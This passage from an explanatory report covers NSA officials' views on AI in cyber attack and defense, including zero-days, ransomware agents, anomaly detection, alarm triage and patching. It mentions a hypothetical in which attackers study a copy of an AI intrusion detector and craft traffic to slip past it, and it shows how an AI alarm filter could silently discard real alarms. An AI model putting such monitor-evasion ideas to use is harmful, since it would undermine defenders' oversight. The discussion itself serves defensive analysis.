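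This reply's weak point is that AI also makes known flaws cheaper to exploit. A gang would switch to zero-days only if the extra income exceeded the extra cost, which isn't certain just because both kinds of attack have become cheaper. For now the objection seems stronger than the reply, because there are still plenty of unpatched victims. It would weaken quickly if they became scarce.

None of these cases shows a ransomware gang successfully using a zero-day that AI had found, but this is weak evidence against Luber. Amazon and SOCRadar learned as much as they did because the attackers had left their own systems open to the internet. A more careful gang could use AI to find a zero-day and leave no sign of how it did so.

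### McCormack's observation

Two months before Luber spoke, McCormack gave a more restrained account of what the NSA was seeing. He spoke at the TechNet Cyber conference in Baltimore on Thursday, 4 June 2026, based on the weekday given in AFCEA's *Stealth in the Face of Adversaries* and the conference dates in its *2026 TechNet Cyber Innovation Showcase* (2026). McCormack said the agency did "not see a lot of actors currently using AI" for what they did inside a network, but that they were "absolutely loving AI" for spear phishing.

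McCormack's account conflicts with Luber's less than it seems to. McCormack was describing what attackers did after getting in, and a zero-day is usually a means of getting in. He said that working out which of a target's internet-facing systems offers a way in used to take a great deal of human effort, and that AI had made it "child's play". He was also describing the present, while Luber mostly described what could follow.

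They may also have had different attackers in mind. McCormack focused on patient, "top-tier" adversaries who study a network for a long time before acting, and contrasted them with ransomware actors, who start "bouncing around" at once. A fast, noisy agent is a much greater risk for an intruder who wants to pass for an employee than for a gang that intends to announce itself within days.

The two accounts come closest to disagreeing over zero-days. AFCEA reported McCormack as saying that attackers still commonly used them, but less often than before, and that they relied on "an incredible amount" of known flaws. (The article has "end days", evidently a mishearing of "n-days", the term for known flaws.) If attackers were using fewer zero-days overall, Luber's "that's changed" would look premature as a description of 2026. Both could still be right if states were using fewer because stolen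 passwords and known flaws worked well enough, while gangs were starting to use more. McCormack gave no figures, so his remarks can't show whether that was happening.

His point about AI inside networks has become outdated faster. The Aurora case became public in August and the INC and The Gentlemen case in October, and in both the attackers used agents after getting in. On 3 November the security firm Bitdefender described an attack on European schools by the 3AM ransomware group, carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Baciu writes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that it was the first such attack the firm had investigated. McCormack had said in June that the NSA was watching for the moment when this use of AI "really kicks into high gear". Chinese state hackers had already used agents inside victims' networks in the campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, but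 these reports of ransomware gangs doing the same came after McCormack's remark.

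## AI in defense and the NSA's own use of it

In March 2024, shortly before Luber became director of cybersecurity, the NSA briefed reporters at its headquarters. The Cipher Brief reported that officials were eager to use AI more in the agency's defensive work, and quoted Luber as saying, "That's been a focus for us." The article contains nothing else from him, and the rest of its material on AI comes from Joyce, his predecessor, or from the reporter.

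Luber confirmed that the NSA was working on this, but did not say which systems it used or how well they performed. His word "focus" is also ambiguous. In September 2023, Nakasone had said that the agency used AI "primarily within our signals intelligence mission" and that he would look at it differently for cybersecurity, according to Defense One (2023). Luber may have meant that priorities had changed since then, or only that his staff were interested.

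Outsiders have had little information to check this against. In March 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the NSA and two other agencies for records on their use of AI, which NSA officials had said included monitoring US networks. The agencies had released nothing by the time the group sued in April, according to ACLU (2024). The delay alone proves little, since seven weeks is a short time for a secret agency to answer such a request.

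### Finding intruders who use no malware

Traditional antivirus software compares the files on a computer with signatures, which are fingerprints of known harmful files, and raises an alarm when one matches. Volt Typhoon left very little for it to match. The hackers logged in with stolen passwords and sometimes created new accounts, The Cipher Brief reported. They also sent their traffic through hacked routers in the United States, so their internet addresses didn't look suspicious. Once inside, they ran ordinary system commands, and a signature for those would also flag every administrator who used them.

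Anomaly detection looks instead at when each account usually logs in, from where, which machines it reaches and which commands it runs. Suppose a billing clerk at a water company logs in on weekday mornings and opens two programs. One night the clerk's account lists every other user on the network and tries to reach the computers that control the pumps. The password is correct and the commands are legitimate, but the account has never done anything like this before.

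Luber described much the same behavior in April 2024, without mentioning AI. He told IT Brew that Volt Typhoon used "elevated credentials" to explore networks, often looking for access to the equipment that runs physical processes. The NSA advice listed in the same article included noting the times, frequency, duration and locations of remote log-ins, which is the kind of data an anomaly detector needs.

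Joyce connected this to AI in January 2024, when he said that machine learning helped reveal the Chinese intruders because their accounts "don't behave like the normal business operators", according to Fordham Now. At the March briefing he called AI "one of the tools" that could examine a large volume of network activity and identify what was normal.

The method can miss hackers who use an account they created, because the account has no past behavior to compare against. If the hackers were already inside the network while the software was learning, it may also treat their activity as normal. That is a serious problem with Volt Typhoon, because US agencies reported in February 2024 that the group had kept access to some networks for at least five years.

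Attackers can also study the detector. Mammen, Kline and Wall, of the NSA's AI Security Center, describe a hypothetical case in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's research journal, The Next Wave. In their scenario, hackers obtain a copy of the AI system that guards a military base's internet connection. They find that it catches intrusions very well, so they craft slightly unusual but innocent-looking traffic to get past it. The system's owners routinely retrain it, and the three writers call this retraining "its power and its weakness".

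It is unclear how many of the Volt Typhoon intrusions AI helped find. The Cipher Brief credited it with helping to uncover "some" of them but gave no number and named no victim. People and partnerships seem to have mattered more in the original discovery. In its review of fiscal year 2024, the NSA (2024) says it and industry partners identified the group in 2023, and its account of this does not mention AI. The agency also says it helped a partner company discover a Volt Typhoon hacker who was targeting a supplier of software to the military. Luber attributed his knowledge of new incidents to "industry and incident response reporting".

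Joyce said in March 2024 that the NSA was still finding victims. AI most likely helped with this later search, when analysts already knew how the group behaved. Finding more victims of a known group is useful, but easier than spotting an unknown group.

### False alarms

Hostile log-ins are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. As an invented example, suppose that 10 out of 1,000,000 log-ins are hostile, and that a detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It would raise 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real.

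Suppose an AI model reviews each alarm before a person sees it. It might check whether the employee is traveling, or whether a manager approved the unusual work. If it removes 95 percent of the false alarms and keeps all the true ones, about 50 false alarms remain, and the share of alarms that are true rises to about 15 percent. At ten minutes per alarm, the time staff spend reviewing them falls from about 168 hours to 10.

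| Invented case | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Hostile log-ins missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 1 |
| With AI review that keeps every true alarm | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 1 |
| With AI review that wrongly discards a third of the true alarms | 6 | about 50 | 11% | 4 |

In the last row, the staff would still see a large improvement, since 11 percent of their alarms would be real, but four of the ten hostile log-ins would now get through. The staff could easily miss this, because nobody investigates the alarms the model throws away. A security team would have to check a sample of the discarded alarms, or stage fake intrusions, to find out.

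Joshua Saxe, a former NSA contractor who later led technical work on AI security at Meta, thinks human review is the main limit on network monitoring. He told ChinaTalk in 2026 that even huge cloud companies have only "dozens or scores" of people doing this review. If he is right, AI could help defenders a good deal just by sorting alarms, even if it judged each one no better than a skilled analyst.

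### The NSA's other documented uses

The most concrete example from Luber's time as director is an AI-driven penetration testing service, described in the review of fiscal year 2024. Penetration testers attack a network with its owner's permission to see what a real intruder could do. The NSA added the AI-driven version to the services it offers defense suppliers, many of them small businesses. In a small pilot, companies found more than 25,000 vulnerabilities in their networks and quickly fixed thousands of the most serious.

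The pilot shows that the service finds many problems, but not how many of them an ordinary scanner would have found. Luber's share of the credit is also unclear, because Joyce was in charge for the first half of the fiscal year, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. Luber's letter at the front of the review is mostly about partnerships and does not mention AI.

In the review, the NSA reported that adversaries were using AI for spear phishing, for deepfakes meant to erode confidence in democracy, and as a "co-pilot" for state hackers during operations. These uses match the phishing, influence operations and intrusions that Luber discussed in March 2026, so he may have been returning to a list that his directorate was already using in 2024.

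Researchers at the NSA and the Georgia Tech Research Institute tried using large language models on threat intelligence, which is information about hacking groups and their methods. Much of it arrives as written reports that someone has to read and turn into something a security team can act on. Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's research arm, described their system in The Next Wave as a prototype that processes and enriches this information so that defenders can apply it quickly. The article's title includes the word "forecasting", but in his summary Ziring describes putting current intelligence to use faster, which is a more modest aim than predicting attacks.

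In the same issue, Mammen, Kline and Wall argued that the knowledge that lets a model help attackers exploit software also makes it useful for patching and network defense. They wrote that the AI Security Center planned to use such models to find vulnerabilities and threats.

The NSA's more ambitious plans for AI date from after Luber's time. By April 2026 the agency had access to Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had held back because of its hacking abilities, while CISA did not, as Sabin reported in *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The NSA could use the model for both offense and defense. Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said "we want access to all models", according to GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*. He added that AI should enhance the agency's analysts, not replace them, and that people give final approval on whether its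 AI systems comply with the law. Imbordino hopes to use AI to triage intelligence, Defense One reported in September 2026.

### Zero trust and shared intelligence

Luber's advice to defenders was much more about network design than AI. On the NSA's podcast, he said that researchers had found nine major flaws that year in perimeter defenses, the products meant to keep intruders out. He said relying on the perimeter alone was "not a good plan". According to the agency's review, the flaws affected systems from at least five companies, and China had exploited them.

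His alternative was zero trust. An organization divides its network into segments, gives each user access only to what their job requires, and keeps verifying users' identities. An intruder with the billing clerk's password could then reach the billing system but not the pumps. Zero trust complements anomaly detection by limiting what an intruder can reach when the detector misses a hostile log-in, as it always did at least once in the invented example. It also gives the detector more data, because an intruder who tries to move between segments leaves a record.

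However, zero trust is slow to build. Someone has to work out what access every user and machine needs, and old industrial equipment often has no good way to check who is giving it commands.

Luber also argued for sharing intelligence, telling a conference in Washington on 9 October 2024 that no single entity had "the silver bullet" (The Washington Times, 2024). Joyce had favored removing classified details before sharing intelligence with companies because, he said at Fordham, the employees who can fix a problem usually have no security clearance. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center grew from one industry partner to more than 1,300 in four years, according to the agency's review.

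According to the review, the center's program blocked 3.4 million threats against just over 20 companies that supply the US military in Europe, and 3.2 million of those blocks came directly from NSA information. Most of those threats might never have led to an intrusion, so a smaller example is more persuasive. The NSA found that several military transport contractors were running software with known flaws, and that hackers were trying to exploit those flaws. It alerted the companies, which installed the fixes within hours and confirmed that nobody had got in. They could act that quickly partly because the NSA had told them exactly which flaws mattered.

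### Whether AI favors defenders

Luber does not appear to have said publicly which side AI favors. Joyce has, and his view became much less reassuring for defenders. In January 2024 he said that AI was "in the near term" an advantage for defense. That October he told The Cipher Brief that "the advantage is with the defenders", because computers excel at finding anomalies in large amounts of data. That argument still holds, but his other one, that AI could not find zero-days, no longer does.

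Nextgov reported that Joyce said on the August 2026 panel with Luber that attackers were coming at "machine-speed" and defenders were not. An AI agent can look for weaknesses around the clock, while defenders still rely on people to review alerts, approve updates and respond to suspicious activity.

Defenders could respond faster by letting software lock any account that looks suspicious, but in the invented example, the detector alone would then interrupt about 1,000 legitimate log-ins to stop 9 hostile ones. Adding a good AI review would reduce those interruptions to about 50, which many organizations could accept. Defenders therefore have to wait until false alarms are rare before automating their response. Attackers can tolerate more mistakes, because an agent that fails to get into one network can try another.

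Joyce's most controversial proposal was to "blindly accept patches" for devices connected directly to the internet. Companies usually test a patch before installing it widely, because a faulty one can crash their computers, as a defective update from the security firm CrowdStrike did around the world in 2024. Joyce argued that attackers may now exploit a newly announced flaw before the tests are finished, and he would rather risk an outage than expose an organization to ransomware.

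This advice seems right for many internet-facing devices, which attackers can find and probe at any time. It is harder to accept for a hospital or a power company, where an outage may do as much harm as an attack. Accepting patches blindly also means trusting that nobody has tampered with them. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network management software, and thousands of organizations installed it. Nextgov attributes the advice to Joyce alone, so it shouldn't count as Luber's.

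The NSA's current leadership is also urging faster patching. In June, Imbordino signed the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) with his counterparts at allied agencies and CISA. They warned that delay is especially risky for operational systems, which often go a long time between updates, but they did not recommend skipping tests. They wrote that AI accelerates threats and will improve defense "over time". In early 2024, Joyce had expected defenders to benefit in the near term, so the agency's public position had changed considerably in about two and a half years.

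Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant and now runs another called Armadin, was blunter in April 2026, predicting a "near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged", Sabin reported. The main reason is that finding and exploiting a flaw is much easier than patching it. A month earlier, Mandia and two other security leaders, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos, had said that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Mandia has a commercial interest in such warnings, but he also expected fear of American retaliation to keep hackers from seriously attacking critical infrastructure.

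Saxe takes the opposite view of the record so far. Even after the Hugging Face break-in, he told ChinaTalk that AI had been more useful for defense than for offense. Defenders had used it to fix tens of thousands of vulnerabilities, while attackers still relied mostly on deceiving people and on known flaws. Software makers can also run the same bug-finding tools on their code before they release it, an advantage that attackers can't easily match. Saxe thinks defenders would come out ahead if they used AI as well as they could, but he describes the rollout as slow and difficult. He has also co-founded a security company, so he isn't disinterested either.

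Saxe's evidence is good on what attackers have done so far, and it matches the ransomware cases from 2026. It is weaker on how much safer anyone is, since customers may not have installed many of those fixes. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. So Mandia's window and Saxe's tens of thousands of fixes can both be real. Saxe himself thinks it reasonable to expect cybercrime to get a lot worse over the next few years.

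Google can search its own code, fix it and send the result to its users automatically. Saxe contrasted companies like that with a regional hospital network, where one or two IT staff may handle security. Such a network relies on others for patches and has nobody to investigate even 59 alarms. Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said in September 2026 that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", according to CyberScoop. Organizations without money or staff will struggle to use that time. Haugh, the former NSA chief, had warned in April that the shift would hit them hardest and that they would need federal help. He questioned whether Cairncross's office and "what is left at CISA" could produce a plan that Congress would fund.
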